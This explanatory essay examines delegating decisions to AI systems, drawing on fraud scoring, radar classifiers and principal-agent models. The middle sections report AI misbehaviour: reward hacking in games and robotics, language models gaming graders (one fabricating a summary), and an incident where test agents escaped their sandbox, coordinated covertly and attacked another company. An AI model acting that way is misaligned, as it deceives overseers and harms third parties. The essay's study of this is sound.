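# Delegating decisions to AI systems: what to hand over, under what conditions, and what it means for defence and intelligence

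## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Delegating a decision means letting another party choose and act, within any limits the delegating side has set, without approving each choice. The principal is the person or body that hands over the decision and bears its results, and the agent is the person, firm or machine that decides on the principal's behalf. A thermostat that switches on a boiler is a simple example. Engineers and psychologists have studied which decisions to hand over, and how completely, since at least 1951, first for air traffic control and later for undersea vehicles and aircraft. Much of the vocabulary in current arguments about AI, in both business and defence, comes from that work.

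Card payments are a good first case because the handover is often complete, and customers rarely notice it until a purchase fails. When someone taps a card, the merchant's bank sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it (Visa, 2026). Along the way, software scores the payment for signs of fraud. Visa said in 2019 that its models examined more than 500 risk attributes per transaction in about a millisecond. Mastercard (2024) says that its newer system takes under 50 milliseconds and that its scoring tool helps banks with 143 billion transactions a year. That is about 4,500 a second, so a one-second glance at each payment would occupy about 4,500 people around the clock. A bank that blocks a payment within milliseconds does so before any employee has seen it. These are the companies' own figures, but the conclusion would hold even if they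 were wrong by half.

"The system blocked my card" describes four things as if they were one. The amount, the shop and the customer's past purchases are information. The fraud score is advice, because it doesn't stop the payment by itself. Comparing the score with a cut-off and settling on "decline" is the decision, and the refusal sent to the shop's terminal is the action.

The same product can either advise on a decision or make it. The scoring tool Mastercard launched in 2016 gave card issuers a predictive score, along with defined thresholds for alerts and declines (CU Times, 2016). According to *Mastercard rolls out artificial intelligence across its global network* (Fuels Market News), a bank could feed the score into its existing fraud controls or switch on the full tool, which made the decisions in real time. The score might be identical either way, but only in the second case did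 the bank give Mastercard's tool the power to refuse a customer.

Even the first arrangement does not have to involve a person. A bank's existing fraud controls may be another program with its own cut-off, in which case one machine advises another, which then decides. Visa correctly states that the account holder's bank makes the decision, but that does not show whether anyone who works there took part.

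### Authority and autonomy

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers, argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a job transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, as well as dividing up the work. The bank does transfer authority to its scoring model, but responsibility and accountability fit the case less well, since a model cannot refund a customer or answer to a regulator. For machines, it is easier to defend a narrower definition, in which the principal transfers the authority to choose but remains responsible and accountable for the results.

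Automation is a broader term than delegation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines it as a device or system independently doing something a person used to do. That includes a motor that lifts a gate, which involves no decision. The definition also fits the card network poorly, because staff never checked payments one by one at anything like the present volume.

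*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on supply chains, distinguishes a system's authority, meaning which decisions it is allowed to make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. A fraud system that may decline payments of any size but passes nine in ten doubtful cases to an analyst has wide authority and fairly modest autonomy. A program that runs unattended all night but may only write recommendations to a file has plenty of autonomy and almost no authority. A principal can change either one without changing the other. Monitoring is a further variable, which Tomašev and colleagues list separately from autonomy. A principal can watch an independent system continuously, check it at intervals, or check it only when a particular event occurs.

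More autonomy does not necessarily mean better performance, either. Trumpler and colleagues tested their autonomy score in the beer distribution game, a standard simulation in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. They found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its firm's costs. Higher autonomy helped firms nearer the factory and harmed those nearer the customer. One simulated game proves little about real supply chains, but this result is a reason not to treat a high autonomy score as either a merit or a fault.

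### Stages and levels

A principal can hand over part of a decision and keep the rest. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They wanted a basis for choosing what to automate and how far, because they argued that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

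The stages nearly match the four parts of the blocked payment, except that advice can come from either analysis or selection. A fraud score comes from analysis. A recommendation to decline the payment comes from selection and hands over more of the decision, because the machine has already picked an action, even though the analyst can overrule it.

How far the machine goes at a given stage is a separate matter. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale, which has ten levels of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Later authors reworded the levels slightly, and the table paraphrases the common later version. Its last column roughly matches the levels to the "loop" terms explained below the table.

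| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone | No machine involved |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
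| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, if there is still something to stop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until that person approves each action. A person on the loop can watch the machine and stop it, and a person out of the loop does neither. These terms are coarser than the scale, because a person at level 2, who sees every option, and a person at level 5, who sees one proposal and a button to approve it, both count as in the loop. The terms are common in the debate over autonomous weapons, and people often use them as though they settled it.

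Level 7 fits badly because whether anyone is really on the loop depends on how fast the machine acts and whether someone can undo the action, and a system diagram shows neither. If the action takes an hour, a person who learns of it in the first minute can still intervene. If it takes a second, the person can prevent only the next one. An article in the aviation-safety library SKYbrary makes a related point about pilots and air traffic controllers, who have argued for years over whether operators should stay in the loop. It says that the choice isn't binary, and that the useful argument is over which level of automation to use.

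The person on the loop also has a peculiar job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs in which operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

One number rarely describes a whole system, because the level of automation can differ from stage to stage. A car's satellite navigator collects and analyses traffic data without help, suggests a single route (level 4) and leaves the steering to the driver (level 1). Plain cruise control gathers almost nothing beyond the car's speed, but acts on the throttle by itself. The bank's fraud system operates near the top of the scale at all four stages when a score passes the decline threshold. When a score reaches only the alert threshold, collection and analysis stay automatic, but the choice may drop to level 4 or 5 while someone at the bank contacts the account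 holder. A claim that a system "keeps a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete without the stage at which the human is involved.

Critics complained that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation gave designers no guidance. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two never intended to give any and wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The scale works well for that purpose, but less well when people treat level 10 as the goal and every lower level as immature. It also doesn't measure how well a person controls the system. Highly automatic brakes, for example, can give a driver more command over the car.

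### Approving what a machine has ranked

Official descriptions mislead most easily at levels 2 to 5, which all leave the formal decision with a person. Suppose a bank's software flags 1,000 payments in a day, and its analysts have time to examine only the 50 at the top of the list. Formally, a person decided every case that ended in a frozen account, but the software decided which 950 payments nobody would examine. If it ranked the payments badly, careful review of the top 50 will not correct the mistake.

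Trumpler and colleagues argue that a system that interprets and prioritises information already holds delegated authority when the situation is being assessed, before anyone draws up a plan. In their scheme, the human usually validates the system's interpretations and defines the objectives. Validation is difficult because the analyst mostly sees the information that the system has ranked highly.

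If reordering the list would change which accounts are frozen, even with the same analysts and instructions, then the ranking is making part of the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against available evidence, adds to the ranking's influence, but the ranking would affect the outcome without it because even perfectly sceptical analysts would open only 50 files.

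Managers who pick from a shortlist drawn up by an assistant are still regarded as making the appointment, but they have delegated the power to exclude candidates. This seems harmless because the manager usually knows roughly how the assistant sifted the applications and can ask to see the rejected ones. A person approving a machine's proposals is in a similar position only if they have some idea of what the machine left out, enough time and independent information to judge the rest, and the practical freedom to refuse. Without those conditions, a system nominally at level 5 behaves much more like one at level 6 or 7, and the principal should treat it that way when working out what has been delegated.

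### Fitts's list, and why it aged

A committee of American psychologists gave the classic answer to which decisions belong with the machine in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report edited by Fitts (1951). It contains 11 short statements that compare people with the machines of the day. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the statements.

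The committee judged that people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns in either, improvising and using flexible procedures, storing a lot of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. It judged that machines were better at responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many different things at once. Read literally, the list implies that we should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

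Several entries on the human side are out of date. Long-term storage and recall was a human strength in 1951 and is now routine for computers. Finding patterns was another, and the card networks now do it across hundreds of attributes in a few milliseconds. Fitts and his co-authors expected such changes. They compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not "foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

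Updating the entries would not satisfy the list's harsher critics. De Winter and Dodou report that Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on human error, reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths. In their view, giving a task to a computer to make up for a human weakness also changes the work that remains, and with it what people are good and bad at. Other critics point out that the list doesn't cover tasks that both do equally well or that neither does well, and doesn't allow for moving a task back and forth as conditions change.

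De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main pattern in automation, that people automate a function when a machine does it better than they do. That seems right as an account of why engineers automate, but it's much weaker as a rule for delegating decisions, because it compares average performance and ignores the consequences of a mistake and who would notice one. Fitts and his colleagues also mentioned economics, training and the upkeep of skills, but the list spread more widely than these caveats.

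### Rules, training and agents

The machines on the 1951 list did what their designers had built into them. Rule-based automation still works this way. Its designers write out every response in advance, as when a bank declines any foreign purchase above a set sum. Early expert systems similarly encoded specialist knowledge, and Tomašev and colleagues treat them as a first attempt to delegate routine decisions to software. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards. If the bank used one to detect fraud, its engineers would choose the past transactions and the training method but write no rule for each kind of fraud. Some of the system's behaviour may be unspecified, meaning that nobody wrote it down or asked for it. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out many steps with little human direction, using tools such as databases and email. According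 to Trumpler and colleagues, PactumAI already offers agents that automate a large share of the smaller supplier negotiations at firms such as Walmart.

AI agents are hard to place on the older scales, which cover only who makes a decision that someone has already identified. In the progression that Trumpler and colleagues describe, a person sets the goal at every level of autonomy. The machine first takes over execution, then forming tasks, then dividing the goal into parts, and finally interpreting what the goal means. A bank that sets a decline threshold knows which decision it has delegated, but a firm that tells an agent to get better terms from its suppliers also delegates smaller decisions about whom to approach, what to offer and when to stop. The firm may not have listed these beforehand.

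## What changes when the machine has learned its behaviour?

When a principal delegates a decision to a short written rule, anyone can read beforehand what the rule will do, but nobody can do this with a learned system. In air defence, for example, radar operators see aircraft as tracks, each a series of positions that the radar attributes to one object. Suppose a unit wants software to flag the tracks that deserve a closer look. It could write a rule that flags anything flying faster than 800 km/h below 1,500 metres. Or it could train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on several years of tracks that analysts have labelled as worth flagging or not. These figures are invented, and real systems are more elaborate.

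### One radar screen, two programs

An officer who has never written software can read the rule and object to it. Before anyone switches the radar on, she can work out that fast jets landing at a nearby air base will set it off and that a slow drone never will. The classifier is a large set of numbers that training has adjusted, and reading them all would not tell her what it does with a slow drone. She can still inspect the past tracks, the labels and the training method, and test the classifier on any track she likes.

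Testing also differs. The rule has two thresholds, so a tester tries tracks just above and just below each. If the answers are right there, they are very probably right everywhere, because the program treats 900 km/h the same as 950. For the classifier, testers usually hold back some of the labelled tracks from training and count the errors on them. If it scores 98%, the unit can expect it to get roughly 98% of similar tracks right, but can't tell which ones. A correct answer on one track doesn't guarantee a correct answer on another that looks almost the same.

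Anyone who knows a track's speed and altitude can predict whether the rule will flag it, even if nobody has seen such a track before. The only general way to find out whether the classifier will flag a track is to run it, because nobody has a description of its behaviour that is shorter than the program itself. This is true even though the classifier will normally give the same track the same answer each time.

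None of this makes the rule good. The classifier can take account of turns, climbs and flight paths, and may well flag far fewer airliners to the crew. But it will also show some unspecified behaviour, which can come from the training data, the reward or inputs that training never covered.

### Data that fit several rules

Suppose every past track worth flagging came in low and from the north. A classifier could learn to flag low tracks, tracks from the north, or some mixture of the two, and all of these rules would do equally well on the held-back tracks, which contain the same coincidence. The unit would find out which rule the classifier had learned when something came in low from the south.

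D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on data held back from training. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same data by the same method, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. On the standard test, all 50 identified about 75.9% of the images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A buyer with only the standard scores would have had no reason to prefer one model to another, although some were noticeably more accurate on the pixelated images.

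The same thing happened with models that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that changing the seed made performance on an unfamiliar type of camera vary more than the standard tests had suggested. Larger image models, first trained on 300 million pictures, showed a similar pattern. The problem persists in medical imaging, where *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes requiring stronger evidence for claims that one model beats another. A retrained model can therefore keep its test score and still behave differently, which matters to people who are used to the old one.

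### Rewards met in ways nobody wanted

Some systems learn from a reward, a score that rises when they do well, instead of from labelled examples. Their designers have to turn what they want into that score, and training then reinforces whatever behaviour raises it. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores highly but that the developers or users did not intend.

The best-known case involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it in a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. Researchers trained an agent to maximise the game's points, assuming that points would reflect progress towards finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track,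 but scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Having a person judge the result instead can also fail. In another experiment in the collection, people compared video clips of a robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. But fixing one loophole is not always enough. In an exercise based on the game StarCraft II, agents let their enemies' shields recover to earn points for damaging them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

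Language models do this as well. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models, mostly from 2025, on eight kinds of task that they could pass by improper means. Every model did so at least sometimes in most of the eight. One task was to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and the model had information showing that the scoring program checked little more than the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the missing article. The paper also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the later version gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or allowing it to give up, substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

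### Inputs unlike the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that trained on daytime images and may meet very different ones at night. Engineers call this change distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues measured its effect on 50 image classifiers. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the classifiers' average accuracy was 25.9%, about 50 percentage points below the same models' score on the standard test.

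The classifier's confidence may not reveal its mistakes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that unfamiliar inputs can produce answers that are wrong and highly confident. It adds that spammers and fraudsters sometimes deliberately shift the data to escape detection. An air force has the same incentive, so a radar classifier is likely to receive its least familiar tracks when mistakes would do the most harm.

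Shift is especially hard to detect when the inputs look the same as before but the right answer has changed, as would happen if hostile aircraft began to follow an airline route. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examined classifiers that can decline to answer when they are unsure. Within 2,000 checks, monitoring detected a small shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time. When the shift was four times as large, recalibrating the system with fresh labels led it to decline every case, which is at least safe but returns all the work to people.

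For these reasons, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of a test as part of the result. A 98% score on peacetime tracks from one coast applies only to that coast in peacetime, so the unit needs new evidence before it relies on the classifier anywhere else.

### Why agents widen the gap

The radar classifier takes in a track and returns a flag. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as working in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts with the available tools, observes what happened and repeats. An agent with only ten possible actions at each of 20 steps could follow 100 billion billion sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Real agents have far more than ten options at each step because they can write their own messages and computer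 commands.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures, because agents are designed to be flexible. They add that thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most organisations can afford. Testing before release therefore covers only a sample of what an agent might do, and the size of that sample limits what can be concluded when the tests find no failures.

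The loop also produces a distribution shift. Each action changes the files, messages or systems that the agent observes next, so one odd early step can lead to a situation that no tester set up. Good results can also be accidental. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on small text puzzles with a hidden safety score. In a puzzle about whether an agent lets people interrupt it, the models scored well on safety because they had misunderstood the puzzle.

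### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity exercises. Each requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately on isolated virtual computers, and it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

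The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, but joined anyway.

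Many of these agents had impossible exercises, which the designers of ExploitGym had not intended. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions.

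OpenAI's explanation involves all three sources of unspecified behaviour. Training had rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI found that such behaviour had increased during the training runs. The company had also trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to agents without the tool. That looks like underspecification, since rewarding collaboration through an approved channel doesn't determine what an agent will do without one. Finally, the message board put the models in a situation unlike those in their usual training.

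The company made this diagnosis itself, with hindsight. METR's team had six days on site, concentrated on a single week and left much of the reading to AI tools it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI reports that its product settings can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If so, the incident is better evidence about capable agents under light restraint than about the products customers use.

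OpenAI had warnings. In late May, staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After an alert on 27 June, the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed signals, which seems fair. By then OpenAI could have foreseen another escape of some kind, but it could hardly have foreseen that agents would attack another company to satisfy a check that did not exist.

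### Written rules surprise people too

A defender of learned systems can reply that ordinary software also surprises its makers, and the incident supports this. The agents escaped through flaws in conventional programs, which the developers hadn't found even though they could have read every line. The radar rule's behaviour is easy to predict because the rule has only two thresholds. If it also had a few hundred exceptions for airliners, exercises and the local air base, nobody could say with confidence how they would combine.

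Learned systems also often make fewer errors, sometimes because nobody specified their behaviour. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that broke with what players learn as children. Some thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and people now use the idea in their own play. Dharna and colleagues attribute such discoveries and the circling boat to the same process of optimisation. The final result of a Go game shows whether a surprising move worked, whereas a radar unit may never learn whether an aircraft it ignored was hostile.

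The reply is a good argument against preferring rules on principle, but an error count doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose the rule wrongly flags 200 tracks in 10,000 and the classifier only 50. Most of the 200 are jets near the air base, as the officer predicted when she first read the rule, and the crew can check them against the base's flight schedule. The 50 may be scattered, and may include an airliner on its normal route that no person would have picked out. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which can be unreliable in ways that differ from people and that scientists find hard to characterise. Even long experience of colleagues' mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the mistakes a machine will make.

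An enemy can exploit foreseeable errors, for example by learning the rule and flying at 1,600 metres. But these errors are also easier to repair. When the rule fails, a programmer can change a threshold and work out which other tracks the change will affect. Engineers who retrain the classifier have to test it again to find out what else has changed. Until the rule is fixed, the unit can assign someone to watch for the slow drones it always misses, but the unit may not learn what the classifier misses until something has got past it.

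## When is it rational to delegate to an agent you do not fully trust?

People often delegate to others whose reasoning they can't inspect. A patient lets a surgeon make decisions during an operation, and an investor pays an adviser whose fees she would rather avoid. Economists study such arrangements in principal–agent theory. In their models, the principal doesn't need to understand how the agent thinks, as long as she knows roughly how well informed it is and what it wants.

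The standard model of delegation goes back to work by the economist Bengt Holmström in 1977. It involves a trade-off, which Ball and Gao (2023) summarise in *Benefiting from Bias*. The principal must give the agent discretion to benefit from what the agent knows, but the agent can use that discretion to steer the decision towards its own preferences.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An overloaded boss with no time to study a proposal approves it for fear of picking something worse, so her subordinate has real authority. Fraud software has similar control when analysts open only the files at the top of its list. Aghion and Tirole also argue that giving up formal authority has a benefit, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder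 to find the best option.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best project is worth 100 to a firm's owner, and her manager's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. She learns enough to choose well 20% of the time, and he does 60% of the time. If she keeps the final say, she can expect 20 from the cases she understands and 38.4 from those that only he understands, or 58.4 in all. If she gives him the final say and nothing else changes, she can expect 56, because she can no longer overrule him when both of them are informed. But if having the final say leads him to learn enough 70% of the time, she can expect 62.

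Most of this benefit disappears with software, because a classifier examines a payment just as thoroughly whether or not someone can overrule it. The case for delegating to a machine therefore rests mainly on its information and the time it saves.

### One decision, four arrangements

Suppose a government must decide how much to spend on repairs after a flood. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to £1 million, and only a local official knows it. The government's loss is the square of its error in millions, so an error of £0.4 million is four times as bad as an error of £0.2 million. The official always wants to spend £0.2 million more than the right amount.

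If the government decides alone, it does best to spend 0.5. Its expected loss is then the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or 0.083.

The government could instead ask the official for advice. If it believed his figure, he would add 0.2 to the truth. If it subtracted 0.2, he would add more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, such an adviser reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Here he can credibly say only whether the right amount is below or above 0.1. The government responds with the middle of the range, 0.05 or 0.55. When the right amount is exactly 0.1, the official wants 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both, so he has no reason to lie when the right amount is lower or higher than 0.1. Each range must be longer than the one before by four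 times the bias, or 0.8, which leaves no room for a third. A range of width *w* comes up with probability *w* and has a variance of *w*²/12, so the expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061.

If the government delegates fully, the official overspends by 0.2 every time, for a loss of 0.2², or 0.040. The government is better off accepting this known error than trying to get the truth from an official who has a reason to distort it.

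It does better still by delegating with a cap. Under Ball and Gao's condition, the best cap equals the average right amount in the cases where it binds. A cap of 0.8 meets this condition because it binds when the right amount is above 0.6, and amounts between 0.6 and 1 average 0.8. In the other 60% of cases the official still overspends by 0.2, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04, or 0.024. In the 40% where the cap binds, the variance of the right amount is 0.4²/12, which contributes 0.4 × 0.4²/12, or about 0.005. The total is 0.029.

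The table repeats the calculation for other biases, with the best cap each time (1 minus the bias).

| Official's bias | Decide alone | Ask for advice | Delegate fully | Delegate with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

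Advice becomes worthless at a bias of 0.25, because the official can no longer credibly distinguish even two ranges. Full delegation remains better than deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.29, and then becomes the worst choice. Capped delegation remains better than deciding alone until the bias reaches 0.5, where the cap is so low that the official always spends 0.5, as the government would have done without him. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal prefers to delegate rather than ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

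Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, so requiring final human approval is a safeguard that can do harm. A related problem arises when the government can change the official's choices. If he picks 0.5, it can infer that the right amount is 0.3 and will be tempted to cut his figure. If he expects that, he asks for more, and they are back in the advice game. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, therefore treat the principal's ability to keep her word as a separate limit on delegation. In their model, where she deals with a series of agents and has a reputation to protect, the best arrangement is often to approve everything up to a threshold, as many firms do with investment projects.

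The principal can also limit what the agent knows. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) shows that at intermediate levels of bias, a less expert agent can serve the principal better than an expert with the same bias. In the flood example, suppose the official can tell only whether the right amount is above or below 0.5, and may spend either 0.25 or 0.75. When it is below 0.5, his best guess is 0.25 and he would like to spend 0.45. That is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so he makes the choice the government wants. Because he knows too little to exploit the difference between their aims, the expected loss is only 0.5²/12, or 0.021, which is lower than with the cap.

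### Accuracy against alignment

In all these models the principal knows the agent's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop that assumption and ask when an AI system is aligned enough to delegate to. Their answer depends on the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its value alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's) and its reach (the range of actions and situations open to it).

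In one of their examples, Alice must decide whether to delegate to Bob, who knows more than she does but has different aims. She can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she always opens it and averages 2. Bob learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared her aims, he would leave the box shut whenever −5 and 3 were the only values left, and she would average 2.33. But Bob values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which. Over the 12 equally likely cases, delegating to him gives her an average of 1.92. His information raises her average by 0.33, but his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should refuse to delegate, though only by a narrow margin.

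### Any decision, or only some

Alice was deciding about one kind of box, but willingness to delegate any decision requires a much stronger condition. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that, when the principal and agent share the same values, the principal is willing to do this if and only if she has what they call total trust in the agent. This means that if she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she also expects it to be at least *t*. In symbols, E[*X* | the agent's expectation of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t* for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*.

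An example shows one half of the equivalence. Suppose the condition fails for crop yields, so that when a model's expected yield is at least 5 tonnes a hectare, the principal expects only 4. The model is offered a bet that pays the yield minus 5, and it accepts exactly when its expected yield is at least 5. The principal expects each accepted bet to lose 1 on average. She would rather refuse the bet herself, so there is at least one decision she should not delegate. Total trust requires that there be no such bet on any subject, and few people could claim to trust anyone that much.

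When values may differ as well, the requirement is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should delegate every decision only if the agent would share each strict preference she would have between options once she knew its beliefs and values. The proof covers all possible decisions. If she and the agent would disagree about two options in some circumstance, however rare, then there is a possible decision in which only that circumstance matters, and she would lose by delegating it.

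A bank's fraud software shows why such a disagreement can rule out delegating everything and still matter little in practice. Suppose the bank loses £100 when it approves a fraudulent payment and £10 when it blocks an honest customer. It should block a payment when the chance of fraud is above about 9%. The software's makers set the cost of blocking an honest customer at £5, so the software blocks payments above about 5%. It therefore blocks payments between 5% and 9% that the bank should approve, at an average cost of less than £5 each. If those are 2% of all payments, this costs the bank under 10p per payment on average, and the bank should still delegate if the software's better detection saves it more than that. In a new market where most payments fell between 5% and 9%, the same software could be a bad choice.

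In the paper's rain example, the principal and the agent share the same aims, but the agent's forecasts are far too cautious. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. She will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price *x* she does not yet know. The agent's forecast will be either 60% or 40%, and she believes it always rains after the first and never after the second. The agent always accepts the bet below a price of 0.4 and always refuses it above 0.6, just as she would have done alone. Between those prices it accepts only when it is going to rain. Delegating is therefore never worse than deciding alone, whatever the price, and is sometimes much better. Yet she would disagree with the agent about some bets. At a price of 0.9, the agent refuses even when its forecast is 60%, whereas she would accept because that forecast would make her certain of rain.

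Reading the forecast and deciding for herself would be better still. If every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely, she gains 0.125 on average by deciding alone, 0.17 by delegating and 0.25 by using the forecast as advice. In the flood example, delegating beat advice because the official would respond to any correction by changing his numbers. The forecaster is badly calibrated but has no reason to mislead her, so she can correct its numbers. If there is time, a principal should find out whether her agent is badly calibrated or has a reason to mislead her before choosing between advice and delegation.

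### Agents that can do more than the principal

A machine often faces decisions that its principal would never have faced. A trading program can accept offers that last a few milliseconds, and an AI agent can negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once. Herrmann and colleagues account for this by comparing how well the principal would do on the problems she would face with how well the agent would do on the problems it would face.

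In this model, the decider can only accept or refuse each bet. The loss is the average size of the decider's mistakes, whether from accepting losing bets or refusing winning ones. The gain is the average size of the winning bets accepted. The score is the loss minus the gain, so lower is better. The principal should delegate if the agent's score on the problems it faces is no higher than her score on the problems she faces.

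In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims. Alice has three boxes to choose from. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and one has a negative value, so she leaves it shut. Bob has the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should delegate even though he is no wiser than she is. She could pay him a fee and still come out ahead. Herrmann and colleagues also show that if the agent's worst option is better than the principal's best, the principal should delegate even to an agent that is trying to harm her. They add that delegating to an agent with more options can make matters much worse if the extra options are bad.

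The score can penalise good decisions, though. Suppose one of Bob's extra boxes contained either 20 or −22 with equal probability. He would be right to leave it shut, and Alice would lose nothing, but missing the 20 would still worsen his score. When two people face different problems, the one who leaves the principal with less can therefore get the better score. Average payoff is a safer measure, and in this example it leads to the same conclusion, with 0.67 per box for Alice and 1.9 for Bob.

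### Where the assumptions fail

The most troublesome assumption is that the government knows the official's bias. Suppose it sets its cap at 0.8 because it believes the bias is 0.2, when the bias is really 0.4. The expected loss rises from 0.029 to 0.088, slightly more than if the government decided alone. An error of that size is easy to make with present AI systems, because models with the same test score can behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

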